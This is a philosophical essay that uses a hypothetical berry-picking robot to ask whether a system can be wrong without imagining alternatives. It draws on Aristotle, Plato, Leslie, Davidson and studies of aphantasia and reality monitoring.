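People who reach these different verdicts agree that a match moves the robot's arm by default. They disagree about whether acceptance by default is a kind of acceptance, or whether a system accepts something only if it could have declined to. We often credit people with beliefs they couldn't have declined. A person who sees a bus coming can't choose to think that the road is clear, but we don't doubt that they believe the bus is coming. The second view has some appeal because we don't usually credit someone with a decision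 if they had no other option, but beliefs are often unlike decisions in this respect.

Even on Spinoza's view, whether the robot is *wrong* about the stone still depends on what a match means.

Neither philosopher supports premise (3), that only representing what is not actual makes falsity possible. For Descartes, a robot that rehearsed its reaches in picture-like simulations would have more ideas but would still need a will before it could be mistaken. For Spinoza, the child who imagines a winged horse is mistaken because nothing else comes to mind. More ideas would give the child a way to stop believing in the horse.

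## Whether error requires imagined alternatives

Premise (3), on the reading that excludes the berry robot, was that a system can be wrong only if it can represent a situation without taking it to be actual. Aristotle, unlike Descartes and Spinoza, seems to support this. In *De Anima* III.3 he argued that sensation is always true and that animals also have *phantasia*, a capacity that can be false. Translators usually call it "imagination", which suggests that for Aristotle error begins with imagining things.

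### Aristotle on phantasia

In *Why Aristotle Needs Imagination*, Caston reads the chapter as an attempt to explain how error is possible. Aristotle complained that earlier thinkers had said nothing about error, and he thought their theories made it impossible because they held that like knows like. Empedocles, for instance, held that a person sees a fire when fiery material flows from it into the eye and meets the fire there. On such a theory, a mental state is always about its cause, and since the cause exists, the state can't be wrong.

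Someone who holds this view could say that error happens when unlike things meet. Aristotle rejected that answer because people often recognise a thing through its contrary. For example, a carpenter uses a straight rule to see that a plank is curved. If the answer were right, the carpenter would be in error, because straight and curved are unlike, but he knows that the plank is curved.

Caston points out that Aristotle's own account of sensation has the same difficulty. When someone sees red, the sense becomes like the red thing that acts on it, so the sensation is about its cause. Aristotle therefore accepted that basic sensations of colours, sounds and flavours are always true. To explain error, he needed another kind of state, whose content could differ from its cause.

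On Caston's reading, phantasia works like an echo. An object stimulates a sense organ, and the stimulation travels to a central organ and produces a sensation. It also leaves a weaker trace, which can reach the central organ later and may change on the way. If you watch a salamander in the afternoon and drink half a bottle of whiskey in the evening, the drink may alter the trace so much that you dream of a fire-breathing dragon, although no dragon caused the dream. Caston explains this by holding that a trace's content depends on its present powers rather than its origin. The trace could now have a certain total effect on the central organ, and it is about whatever a sensory stimulation with the same effect would be about, even if no such stimulation ever occurs.

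Under a similar rule, the robot's stored patterns could be wrong. Suppose a memory fault turns a few green cells red in a saved grid of a bush, and the robot later uses that grid to guide its arm. The grid then affects the arm the way a camera picture of an extra berry would, so it represents a berry that was never on the bush. The robot can make this error without considering the extra berry as a mere possibility.

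Phantasia also covers much more than imagination. Aristotle used it to explain dreams, deliberate picturing, memory, expectation, desire, the passions and action. Caston finds no evidence that Aristotle thought all of these involve viewing mental images. A trace can have its effects without producing any experience. People also can't always control phantasia. For example, the sun looks a foot across even to someone convinced that it is larger than the inhabited world.

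According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle denied phantasia to some lower animals. But Caston thinks Aristotle was committed to granting it to all animals, because he held that every animal has desires and that desire requires phantasia. Either way, many creatures that have phantasia presumably never consider what might be so. Aristotle thought phantasia often plays the role in animal behaviour that belief plays in human behaviour, because it combines with a desire to make the animal move.

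On Caston's reading, Aristotle requires a state that can differ from what is actual, while premise (3) requires a state that the system holds apart from what it treats as actual. Phantasia can be held apart in this way, since Aristotle distinguishes it from asserting or denying, and someone who knows the sun's true size isn't deceived by how large it looks. But an animal that acts on a trace treats it as information about its surroundings.

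### Two objections to Caston

Keeling (2024), in *Aristotle on Perception and Perception-like Appearance*, argues that phantasia doesn't explain false perception at all. His main evidence is the order of the text. Aristotle says that phantasia can be true or false, promises to explain why, and then turns first to perception. He says we are hardly ever wrong that something is white, but we can be wrong that the white thing is a man, or about its size or movement. He then returns to phantasia, which on Keeling's reading initially has the same content and truth value as the perception that caused it. If phantasia gets its falsity from a false perception, it can't be what made the perception false. Caston suggests that the passage only describes when phantasia is reliable, but Keeling replies that Aristotle explicitly offers it to explain how phantasia can be true or false.

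Keeling thinks that falsity comes from *predication*, which is saying one thing of another. Seeing that a white thing is a man involves predication, but merely seeing white doesn't. If this is right, a system can be wrong without imagination, but it may need states with a subject and a property, and philosophers dispute whether pictures have that structure. Keeling also grants that seeing a pale shape as Diares' son requires some stored notion of him, probably formed from earlier perceptions. Keeling doesn't count this as memory, because memory involves an awareness of the past. The robot's stored berry grids play a similar role.

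Arsenault (2025), in *Aristotle on Misperceiving*, argues that Aristotle allowed errors even about colour that involve neither phantasia nor judgment. Suppose Socrates sees a bright red apple from far away and it looks purplish, like a red onion. Aristotle discussed such effects when he explained the rainbow, and Arsenault reconstructs his explanation as follows. Colours lie on a scale from white to black, and lighter colours affect their surroundings more strongly. These effects weaken with distance. A bright red seen from far away therefore affects the eye as a darker colour would up close, so it looks darker.

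A stray trace of an earlier perception would explain less well why the apple always looks darker. If the apple's weak signal allowed such a trace to take over, the apple might just as well look green on one day and yellow on the next. A false judgment can't be the explanation either, because Aristotle thought that animals perceive without judging.

Yet Aristotle said at least seven times that perceptions of this basic kind are true. Arsenault answers that Aristotle used "true" in two senses. Seeing a colour is always true in that it puts the perceiver in contact with a colour, and someone who makes no contact is hallucinating or dreaming rather than seeing wrongly. But the perception can be more or less accurate about *which* colour it is. Similarly, the robot's camera might respond to a real berry but record it as darker than it is because it is far away.

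The dispute is about how to read a few difficult lines of Greek. Caston can explain why the chapter opens with a challenge about error, while Keeling and Arsenault make better sense of how it ends. None of their readings supports premise (3), because none requires an animal to consider what is not the case in order to be wrong.

### Fitting a perception to the wrong memory

Plato described a kind of error that involves only perception and memory in his *Theaetetus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1921), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* dates to about 369 BC. Socrates supposes that every soul contains a block of wax, in which perceptions leave imprints as signet rings do. He has imprints of both Theodorus and Theaetetus. When he sees the two men indistinctly from far away, he hurries to match each sight to its imprint and swaps them,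 like someone who puts a shoe on the wrong foot. He can also make a mistake when he sees only one of them, by matching that sight to the other's imprint.

The model predicts that people whose wax is soft, hard or in a small block will make the most mistakes. Soft wax takes imprints quickly but they soon blur, hard wax takes only shallow ones, and imprints in a small block crowd together, so these people are slow to find the right imprint and often choose the wrong one.

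The berry robot works in much the same way. Its comparison routine fits part of the camera grid to a stored grid. When the robot reaches for the painted stone, it has fitted the sight of a stone to the imprint of a berry. Plato assumes that the imprint of Theaetetus represents Theaetetus, so his model doesn't settle whether the stored grid represents a berry.

A defender of premise (3) could answer that the imprint already represents something that is not actual, since the remembered berry is no longer on the bush. The stored grids are separate from the current camera grid, so perhaps they also count as decoupled. But the robot has had stored grids from the beginning, so if they satisfy (3), the premise doesn't exclude the robot. To exclude it, (3) has to require more than a memory, such as the ability to consider that a berry *might* be there.

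Plato found a mistake that the wax block can't explain. Many people who add five and seven get eleven. Socrates means the numbers themselves, not five men and seven men in view, so there is no perception to match to the wrong imprint. The person takes twelve to be eleven, though they know both numbers. On the wax model, this confusion is possible only when the person perceives the things being counted.

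Plato next compares the mind to an aviary. A person can possess a piece of knowledge without having it in mind, as someone can own a bird without holding it. To use the knowledge, the person has to catch it, and they may catch the wrong bird, a ringdove instead of a pigeon. But then they would be mistaken because of something they know, which Socrates finds absurd. Theaetetus suggests that some of the birds might be pieces of ignorance. That doesn't help, because anyone who caught one would have to take it for knowledge, and Socrates would again have to explain how a person can mistake one thing for another.

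Mistakes in arithmetic show that some errors don't come from matching a perception to the wrong imprint, but not that those errors involve imagined alternatives. A calculator with a faulty circuit might display 11 for 7 + 5 without imagining any alternative, though few people would say that it *believes* the answer. Arithmetic mistakes are more of a problem for the view that sensory-like patterns are enough for false belief, since it is hard to see what pattern could represent a sum without representing particular things to be counted.

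### The out-of-date record

Suppose the robot saves its latest camera grid of each bush. At nine it records a bush with a ripe berry at the top left and moves on. At noon starlings strip the bush. The robot comes back at three with its camera off to save power, steers by the saved grid and closes its gripper on nothing.

The grid was accurate at nine and has not changed since. Keeling and Arsenault both find that Aristotle describes this kind of error, because a trace that outlasts the perception that produced it can become false when the world changes.

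Like the old photograph of the beach, the grid is still accurate about the time it records. But the robot uses the grid as a guide to the present, so the grid's target is the bush as it is at three o'clock.

Decoupling would help the robot avoid this mistake. If it could represent "berry at the top left" as how things were or might still be, separately from its record of the present, it could switch on its camera to check before reaching. Without that ability, it can only treat an old grid as current.

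Even if steering by a saved grid counts as imagining the bush, it would be imagery without decoupling, like picturing the inside of one's fridge, and (3) requires decoupling.

### What decoupling adds

The psychologist Alan Leslie developed the idea of decoupling to explain how young children can pretend. *Pretense and Representation* (Leslie, 1987) starts with *primary representations*, whose function is to represent the world accurately and literally. Perception is a main source of them.

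Leslie distinguishes pretending from acting in error. Someone who jumps up because he thinks he sees a spider on the table acts as if a spider were there, but he isn't pretending. A child who washes her hands with a lump of wood may have mistaken it for soap, or she may be pretending it is soap. The two can look the same from outside, but only the child who is pretending perceives the wood correctly at the time.

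Leslie argues that primary representations alone can't explain pretence. Suppose a child has a symbol, CUP, which she links to the way cups look. If she pretended that a shell was a cup by also linking CUP to the way the shell looks, CUP would come to mean "cup or shell". The shell would then *be* a cup to her, so she could no longer pretend that it was one. Leslie calls this *representational abuse*, and it is much like a disjunction problem that the child creates for herself.

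Leslie proposes that a child who pretends an empty cup is full copies a primary representation and cuts the copy's usual ties to the world. Quotation marks similarly let a writer mention the words "the cup is full" without claiming that it is. The child can use the copy in her game while her primary representation of the cup as empty stays unchanged. Leslie says most children start to pretend in this way between 18 and 24 months of age.

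On this theory, decoupling protects a child's record of the world from her games, but error doesn't depend on it. Leslie's examples of acting in error include being unable to tell shells from cups, and an infant could make that mistake with primary representations alone. He assumes that infants have such representations without testing it, so his theory is not direct evidence against (3). But it shows that someone can take decoupling seriously and still hold that error comes before decoupling.

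Josef Perner gave a related account in *Understanding the Representational Mind* (1991). He held that infants in their first year have a *single updating model* of how things are, in which new information replaces old. During the second year they begin to keep several models at once, so they can represent a past or pretend situation alongside the present one. In his view, children don't understand that a representation can be wrong until they are about four.

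If the robot has a single updating model and returns to the stripped bush with its camera on, it replaces "berry at the top left" with "bare twig". This corrects the error, but the robot has no representation of having been wrong. It would have made the same update if it had watched the starlings take the berry, in which case it would never have been mistaken. To tell a mistake from a change in the world, it would have to keep the old content, along with the time it was about, and compare it with later evidence about that same time.

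### Guesses taken as facts

Some creatures may be able to simulate a situation but not to represent it as merely possible. Leahy and Carey (2020), in *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts*, illustrate this with a ball that is about to drop through a tube with two exits. An adult can represent both that the ball might come out on the left and that it might come out on the right. Leahy and Carey call this a *modal* representation, and it needs a symbol that marks each outcome as possible. The symbol could be a word such as "might" or a mark on a whole picture-like model, such as a grey tint. A creature with only a *minimal* representation of possibility simulates one outcome, say the left exit, and adds it to its model of the world as a fact.

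The evidence includes experiments with three cups. The experimenter hides one sticker in one of two cups, without letting the child see which, and another sticker in a third cup. The child may choose only one cup, and only the third is certain to hold a sticker. Children under four choose the third cup about half the time, and so do chimpanzees when the reward is food. Choosing at random would give 33 per cent. Four- and five-year-olds choose it more than half the time, but still far less than the 100 per cent expected of adults.

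A minimal representation would explain the 50 per cent. The child guesses that the first sticker is in, say, the left-hand cup and takes this as a fact. She therefore has no reason to prefer the third cup, which holds the other sticker, to the left-hand one.

| How the child chooses | Chance of choosing the certain cup | Chance of getting a sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Picks any of the three cups at random | 1/3 | 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3 |
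| Takes one guess as a fact, then picks between two "known" stickers | 1/2 | 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4 |
| Represents both places as merely possible | 1 | 1 |

However, a group average of 50 per cent could have other explanations. If a quarter of the children understood the problem and always chose the certain cup, while the rest picked at random among the three cups, the average would also be 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2. To separate these explanations, we would need to know how consistently each child chose over several trials.

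In another experiment, an experimenter showed children a closed box and asked whether they knew what was in it. Even three-year-olds said they didn't. But if the experimenter first showed them a toy lion and a toy tiger and said he was hiding one of them in the box, three- to five-year-olds usually said they did know, and named one. Leahy and Carey think the children guessed and then mistook the guess for knowledge. They acknowledge that the question is odd, because people often ask "Do you know what's in here?" when they want an answer.

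Several findings suggest that much younger children, and many animals, can represent alternatives after all:

- When great apes, monkeys, birds and elephants know that food is in one of two cups and see that one is empty, they immediately search the other. Children of 20 and 23 months do the same, before they understand the words "not" and "or".
- Twelve-month-olds watched scenes in which a snake and a ball ended up out of sight, one behind a screen and one in a cup. When the infants saw that the snake was behind the screen, they looked at the cup more and their pupils widened more than if they already knew what it held, as if they were working out that it must be the ball.
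- Animals of many species skip difficult trials when a wrong answer costs them a minute's wait and skipping costs only 20 seconds. Twenty-month-olds ask for help if they couldn't see which of two boxes a toy went into.
- Twelve-month-olds who watch a ball bouncing in a box expect it to leave by the side with three openings and not by the side with one, and their looking times suggest surprise if it does the opposite.

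Leahy and Carey hold that minimal representations are enough for these tasks. An ape could guess that the food is in one cup, see that it isn't, and guess again. An infant could run a single simulation of the bouncing ball, in which the ball would usually end up on the side with three openings.

The skipped trials are harder to explain this way, because an animal that treats its guess as fact should have no reason to skip. Perhaps a weak signal can make an animal skip even if it represents no alternatives, just as the robot doesn't reach when a match score is too low. Infants also ask for help more often the longer ago they saw someone hide the toy, but a fading memory could explain this as well as an awareness of several possibilities could. Whether infants and animals have modal representations remains uncertain.

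Neither answer supports premise (3). Leahy and Carey describe a young chimpanzee that looks for its mother by guessing where she is, going there and guessing again if she isn't there. If it can't mark a guess as a mere possibility, it takes something false to be true whenever it guesses wrongly. Marking the guess that way would prevent this error. If Leahy and Carey are wrong, chimpanzees and infants have decoupled representations, but it doesn't follow that a system without such representations can't be wrong.

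### Davidson on belief and surprise

A defender of the original argument could concede that the robot and the chimpanzee can be wrong but deny that they have *beliefs*. Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument of this kind in "Rational Animals" (1982), where he discussed an example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought it right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak tree. Davidson disagreed, for reasons that we can set out in three steps:

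A. A creature has a belief only if it has many other beliefs.

B. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.

C. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has language.

It follows that the dog believes nothing.

In support of A, Davidson supposed that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight and asked whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He saw no good way to answer. He also doubted that the dog could think of the oak as a tree unless it had general beliefs about trees, such as that they need water and that they burn.

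But the dog may represent the oak in a way that doesn't match any English word. Researchers could investigate this by testing whether the dog also barks up lampposts, or at trees too thin for a cat to climb. Animals also seem to connect pieces of information, as the apes do when they learn that one cup is empty and search the other. The chimpanzee looking for its mother uses the layout of the forest and its memory of where it has found her before. These connections fall well short of an adult's beliefs about trees, but it's unclear from A how many beliefs are enough. The simplest berry robot does much worse by this standard, because a match only makes it reach.

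Davidson supported B by appealing to surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you empty the pocket and find none. Davidson held that to be surprised, you have to be aware of a contrast between what you believed and what you believe now. This awareness is a belief about a belief, and it includes the thought that your earlier belief was false. He thought that a creature that could never be surprised in this way could not have beliefs.

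Animals show something that at least resembles surprise. In an experiment reported in 1928, the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh let a monkey watch him put a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. The monkey lifted the cup but left the lettuce, searched around the cup and sometimes shrieked at the people nearby. If the monkey had just replaced "banana here" with "lettuce here", it would have had no reason to keep searching. It seems to have kept some representation of the banana and compared it with what it found.

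That comparison is between a banana and a piece of lettuce, not between two beliefs. In the coin example, you might similarly be comparing the pocket as you expected it to be with the pocket as you find it. If so, surprise may need a decoupled representation, but it doesn't need the concept of belief. Davidson could reply that the monkey is only frustrated and has no idea that it was *wrong*. That may be true, but he then needs a separate reason to think that belief requires the idea of being wrong. The coin example makes it plausible only that *recognising* your own false belief requires that idea.

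In 1999, the philosopher Colin Allen proposed a less demanding standard, under which we may credit an animal with a concept if it can tell some examples from some non-examples, detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and learn from them to do better. Detecting error is important to this standard, but the animal does not need to think about beliefs.

C is also open to challenge. Davidson held that only communication with others gives us the idea of an objective truth that a belief may fail to match. In a 2016 study, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues tracked the eyes of great apes watching films of a person searching for something that had moved while he was away. The apes tended to look first where the person would wrongly expect it to be. This suggests that they can represent a false belief without language. Sceptics reply that the apes may just have learned that people search where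 they last saw things, so the experiment weakens C but doesn't refute it.

If B were true, defenders of (3) would get much of what they want, because any creature with beliefs would have to understand that things might not be as it takes them to be. But B would also imply that the dog and the two-year-old, like the berry robot, have no beliefs, and surprise alone is not a strong enough reason to accept that.

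### Detecting an error and registering a surprise

Mark Bickhard's demand that a system be able to detect its own errors is weaker than Davidson's, because it doesn't require the concept of belief. He argues that animals and people sometimes detect their errors and learn from them, so a theory of representation that makes this impossible must be false. He thinks most theories fail this test. The robot can't check a match against the stone itself, because it has access to the stone only through more of its own states. It also can't inspect the history of selection that, on Millikan's theory, gives the match its content.

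Bickhard proposes instead that representation begins with *anticipation*. In the robot with the pressure sensor, a match might prepare the gripper for something soft. When the gripper closes on the stone, the pressure is too high, and the robot can register this without comparing anything with the stone from outside. Such an anticipation can be false without an imagined scenario, because it requires only a range of expected pressures.

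This is a reasonable demand on a theory, but less plausible as a condition on every error. Suppose the sensor breaks overnight. The next morning the robot prepares its gripper for something soft and reaches for a stone, as it did before. The reach still seems to be a mistake, even though the robot can no longer detect it. Bickhard might reply that robots of this kind can detect such errors even if this one can't, but he would then be accepting that a system can be wrong on a particular occasion without being able to discover it.

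Whether the robot is *surprised* by the hard stone is a further question. Suppose it has learned that 94 of every 100 matches lead to something soft and 6 to something hard. In information theory, a result's *surprisal* measures how unexpected it is. Surprisal is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the system gave the result. A soft object then has a surprisal of about 0.09 bits and a hard one about 4.06 bits. Researchers also use similar measures on models that predict video.

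A system can compute a high surprisal without any belief about its beliefs, so high surprisal is not what Davidson meant by surprise. Nor is it a reliable sign that something was false. If 6 per cent of matches really do lead to stones, the robot's estimate is correct, but it will still register 4.06 bits each time it grips a stone. A soft red sponge produces almost no surprisal, although the robot is wrong about it if a match means "berry".

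The robot would come closer to discovering a mistake if, after registering the high pressure, it marked the content "berry at A4" as false, subtracted one from its berry count, and checked the other places where the same stored grid had produced a match.

Leahy and Carey suggest another way to test whether a system distinguishes its guesses from its facts. If a creature takes its guesses as facts, a false guess should surprise it as much, or as little, as a well-founded belief that turns out to be false. A monkey that had seen the banana go under a cup could be compared with one that had only seen it go under one of two cups. If both searched and shrieked equally when they found the lettuce instead, that would be some evidence that the second monkey had taken its guess as a fact.

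## Human judgment without mental imagery

If false belief required picturing something that isn't there, people who never picture anything would have no false beliefs. Some people report having no mental images, and psychologists can test them and ask what they remember. Psychologists once disputed whether everyone makes at least some judgments without images.

### The Würzburg dispute

In 1901 Karl Marbe, a psychologist at the University of Würzburg, had people make simple judgments, such as which of two weights was heavier, and then describe what had gone through their minds. They often reported sensations and images, but found nothing in them that made the experience a judgment. Karl Bühler, also at Würzburg, later asked his observers harder questions, and they described thoughts without any image. Angell writes in *Imageless Thought* that the dispute also concerned whether a "pure thought"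 could start a voluntary action without any sensation or image.

If the observers were right that they judged without images, such judgments can be false, because people sometimes misjudge which of two similar weights is heavier. They are then wrong about the objects in their hands, and don't need to picture any others to make the mistake.

Edward Titchener, at Cornell University, did not accept the reports. He thought careful observers would find faint sensations and images where the Würzburg observers had found none. He reported images even for abstract words, such as a blue-grey scoop digging into something soft for "meaning".

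Introspection couldn't settle the matter. Titchener could say that an observer who reported no image had overlooked a faint one, and Bühler could say that any image an observer did report merely accompanied the thought. The Brains Blog's *Imageless Thought* (2006) outlines the standard history, in which the two camps got different results and could appeal only to their subjects' introspection. Titchener complained in *The Schema of Introspection* (1912) that psychologists used the word "introspection" for procedures that might be unscientific or even imaginary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *European Responses*, some German psychologists gave up experiments on how the mind works and turned to people's values and motives.

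*Introspection and the Würzburg School* disputes the usual view that the school failed because introspection is subjective and flawed. But even perfect introspection would reveal only whether someone experiences an image, not the underlying representation, as the example of the box with the rabbit showed.

### Drawing a room from memory

*Aphantasia* is the inability to form visual images voluntarily. Francis Galton described people without mental imagery in 1880, but the condition wasn't named until 2015. It affects about 2 per cent of people, many of whom learn only as adults that others have images. Researchers usually identify it with a questionnaire that asks people to visualise scenes, such as a rising sun, and rate how vivid each image is. Scores range from 16, for no image of anything, to 80.

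The questionnaire relies on introspection, but other measures support its results. When each eye sees a different picture, people usually see one picture at a time, and imagining one of them beforehand makes it more likely to appear first. This effect is much weaker in people with aphantasia. They also react less physically when they read frightening text.

*Quantifying Aphantasia through drawing* (Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues, 2020) compared 61 people with aphantasia and 52 people with typical imagery. Participants looked at photographs of a kitchen, a bedroom and a living room for ten seconds each, without knowing what they would do next. They then drew the rooms from memory with a computer mouse, and later copied the photographs while looking at them. Online scorers who knew nothing about the two groups judged what each drawing contained.

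People with aphantasia drew an average of 4.98 objects per photograph from memory, while the others drew 6.32. The groups did not differ significantly when copying, so drawing skill or effort probably doesn't explain the gap. They also did not differ significantly in where they placed the objects they remembered. Both groups were off by an average of 60 to 70 pixels in each direction, in a picture 500 pixels wide.

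People with aphantasia wrote labels on 30 per cent of their drawings from memory, compared with 16 per cent for the other group. One participant explained, "I had to remember a list of objects rather than the picture."

The participants without mental imagery also added fewer objects that weren't in the photograph. Such objects appeared in 3 of their 176 drawings from memory (1.7 per cent) and in 14 of the other group's 152 (9.2 per cent). The difference remained when Bainbridge and colleagues accounted for how many objects each group drew.

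All three false objects drawn by people with aphantasia came from another of the photographs. One person, for example, drew the kitchen's ceiling fan in the bedroom, in the same position it had in the kitchen. That person remembered a real fan but applied the memory to the wrong room, much as Plato's Socrates matches the sight of one man to the imprint of another. Some people with typical imagery added objects that were in none of the photographs, such as a piano in the living room.

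The experiment doesn't establish that imagery supplied the piano. People with typical imagery spent longer drawing from memory than people without imagery, an average of 119 seconds against 71, and may have been more willing to guess. A person who draws a piano as a guess doesn't have to believe that there was one. One group also drew only three false objects, so it is hard to be sure that its errors differ in kind from the other group's.

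People's omissions from the drawings are not false beliefs either. Forgetting a lamp is different from believing there was no lamp, and nobody had claimed the drawings were complete.

### Remembering a word that nobody said

Other experiments suggest that people without imagery are not generally protected from false memories. Pauly-Takacs, Younus and colleagues (2025), in *Aphantasia does not affect veridical and false memory*, tested 113 people with aphantasia and 85 without it. Participants heard six lists of fifteen words and tried to visualise each word. One list included "door", "glass", "pane", "sill" and "curtain", which are all associated with "window", a word that was not on the list. After each list, participants typed the words they remembered. After all six lists, they saw words one at a time and said whether they had heard each one.

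Across both groups, participants recalled 57 per cent of the words they had heard and 40 per cent of the missing words like "window". In the final test they said "yes" to 84 per cent of the words they had heard, 79 per cent of the missing words and 5 per cent of unrelated words. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

This is better evidence of false belief than the drawings, because participants had to say whether they had heard the word. Some answers may have been guesses, but guessing alone wouldn't explain why people said "yes" to the missing words so much more often than to unrelated ones. More than three quarters of the participants with aphantasia had the lowest possible imagery score, meaning they reported no visual images.

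Across the whole sample, people with more vivid imagery did recall slightly more words that were neither on the list nor the missing word. The correlation was 0.14, so differences in imagery would account for about 2 per cent of the variation in these mistakes.

Dando, Nahouli and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world implications of aphantasia*, tested people as eyewitnesses in a mock investigation. Those with aphantasia gave less complete accounts, but they were no less accurate.

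| Study | Task | What people with aphantasia got right | What they got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge and colleagues | Drawing three rooms from memory | Fewer objects, placed about as accurately | Fewer false objects |
| Dando and colleagues | Giving an eyewitness account | Less complete accounts | No more false information |
| Pauly-Takacs and colleagues | Remembering lists of words | About as many words | About as many false memories |

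People without mental imagery don't make fewer errors overall. The clearest reduction is in objects wrongly added to a remembered scene, and that result comes from a single experiment. One possible explanation is that people can get from "door" and "pane" to "window" through word associations, without picturing anything, whereas filling in a half-remembered room may rely more on imagery.

Independent evidence suggests that there is more than one kind of false memory. In *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, Ost, Blank and colleagues (2013) showed 120 people security-camera footage, gave them misleading information about it, and also gave them a word-list test. Both methods produced false memories, but people who made more mistakes on one did not tend to make more on the other (the average correlation was −0.01). Aphantasia could therefore protect against one kind of false memory without affecting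 another.

### Errors that begin with imagining

Imagining an event can make people more confident that it happened, an effect psychologists call *imagination inflation*. In a 1996 study, Maryanne Garry and colleagues asked people how likely it was that various events had happened to them in childhood. Later they had the same people imagine some of these events, such as breaking a window with their hand, and rate all of them again. When people had first rated an event as unlikely, their rating rose more often if they had imagined the event.

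A higher rating alone doesn't show a false belief, because someone may have moved only from "definitely not" to "probably not". It is also unclear whether imagery raised the rating, since thinking about an event in words might also make it seem familiar. An experiment with people who have aphantasia could help to separate these explanations.

*Cognitive and neural mechanisms underlying false memories* (2023) gives one explanation of false memories that does involve imagery. Imagery and perception may overlap in the brain, so people can remember an imagined event in great sensory detail and mistake it for one they experienced. Psychologists call the ability to tell imagined events from experienced ones *reality monitoring*.

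People can also mistake perceiving for imagining while they are perceiving. In 1910 Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects, such as a banana, on a screen. Without telling them, she projected a faint picture of the object there and slowly made it brighter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who walked into the room could eventually see the picture, but the participants never realised they were looking at one. They noticed only that the banana had changed size or orientation. So they falsely believed that they were only imagining it.

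Some attempts to repeat this result failed. Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023) explains that some later experiments tested each person many times, and people who know what a test is about tend to change their answers. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, avoided this problem by asking each person only once. About 270 people looked at flickering visual noise and imagined stripes with a particular tilt. On the last trial, real stripes gradually appeared in the noise until they were barely visible, tilted either the same way as the imagined stripes or at right angles to them. Participants then said whether the stripes had been real or imagined.

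The experiment compared three explanations of how people make this judgment:

- The brain keeps imagined and perceived signals separate, so it makes no difference whether the tilts match.
- The brain treats whatever matches an intention to imagine as imagined. People should then say "real" *less* often when the tilts match.
- The brain adds the two signals together and judges the result real if it is strong enough. People should then say "real" *more* often when the tilts match, and those who do so should also report more vivid imagery.

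To illustrate the third explanation, suppose the real stripes produce a signal of strength 6, imagining them produces one of strength 5, and anything above 10 seems real. Neither signal is strong enough alone, but together they reach 11. If the imagined stripes have a different tilt, the signals don't combine, so the real stripes go unnoticed.

The results fitted this explanation. When the tilts matched, 41 per cent of participants said the stripes were real, compared with 25 per cent when they didn't. Among people whose tilts matched, those who said "real" rated their imagery as more vivid on average, 3.1 against 2.2.

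But the stripes in this experiment were real, so the participants who said so were right. Imagining the same stripes made people right more often, though partly for the wrong reason. A second experiment, with 339 people, did find false beliefs that something was there. The last trial had no real stripes, but some participants said they had seen real ones. They reported more vivid imagery than those who correctly said they had only imagined the stripes.

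Later work supports the idea that imagined and perceived signals mix. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, 102 people tried to detect faint stripes. They were more inclined to report stripes while imagining the same ones than while imagining nothing. The difference between imagining the same stripes and imagining stripes at right angles to them narrowly missed statistical significance. In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025) traced the judgment to the fusiform gyrus, a part of the brain near the temples. People's judgments of what was real depended on the combined strength of imagined and perceived signals there, and fluctuations in the region's activity predicted when they would confuse imagination and reality. Scientific American reports that the region was more active when participants said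 they saw a pattern, whether or not one was there.

### Why imagining creates a risk

In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) explain why a brain might risk confusing imagination with perception. To work out whether a couch will fit through your front door, you can imagine turning it, using what you have learned about how objects move. A brain could do this in a separate imagination system and never confuse the result with perception, but that system would need its own copy of everything the perceptual system has learned, which would be wasteful.

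Copying only the representation of the couch would take fewer resources, but it wouldn't be enough to work out what happens next. Similarly, a photograph of a video game shows the current state of play but not the rules that determine what follows. This raises a question for Leslie's theory that a pretending child copies a representation and cuts the copy's ties to the world. To work out what happens when someone tips the pretend cup, the child needs the copy to stay connected to what she knows about cups and liquids.

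A third option is to reuse the perceptual system. This makes the predictions as reliable as what the system has learned, but the same activity can come from a real couch or an imagined one, so the brain has to work out which. It could check for missing detail, since imagined scenes are usually less rich, or for signs that it is producing the activity deliberately. Neither test is perfect. Some images come to mind uninvited, and people also direct their perception deliberately when they pay attention. Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain probably has to weigh several clues.

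Imagination therefore makes a new kind of error possible, in which a system mistakes its own simulation for a perception. The berry robot can't make this error because it never simulates anything. This may explain some of the appeal of premise (3), that only representing what is not actual makes falsity possible. But mistaking a stone for a berry is a different error, which a system without simulations can still make.

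### What people without imagery can still do

People with aphantasia lack mental imagery, which is one format for imagined scenarios. Unlike the robot, though, they are still capable of decoupling, which means representing a situation without believing it is real. For example, they can suppose in words that a bus will be late without believing that it will. Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020), in *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, found that people with aphantasia report imagining the future less vividly, but did not find that they can't imagine it at all.

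The word-list experiment therefore counts against the view that false belief needs conscious visual images, but not against (3), because a person who wrongly says they heard "window" can still consider the possibility that they didn't.

Some participants may also have used non-visual images. Dawes and colleagues found that some people with aphantasia have imagery in other senses. The participants in the word-list experiment heard the words, so someone who couldn't picture a window might still have imagined the sound of the word "window". Pauly-Takacs and colleagues did not separate people who lack only visual imagery from those who lack imagery in every sense.

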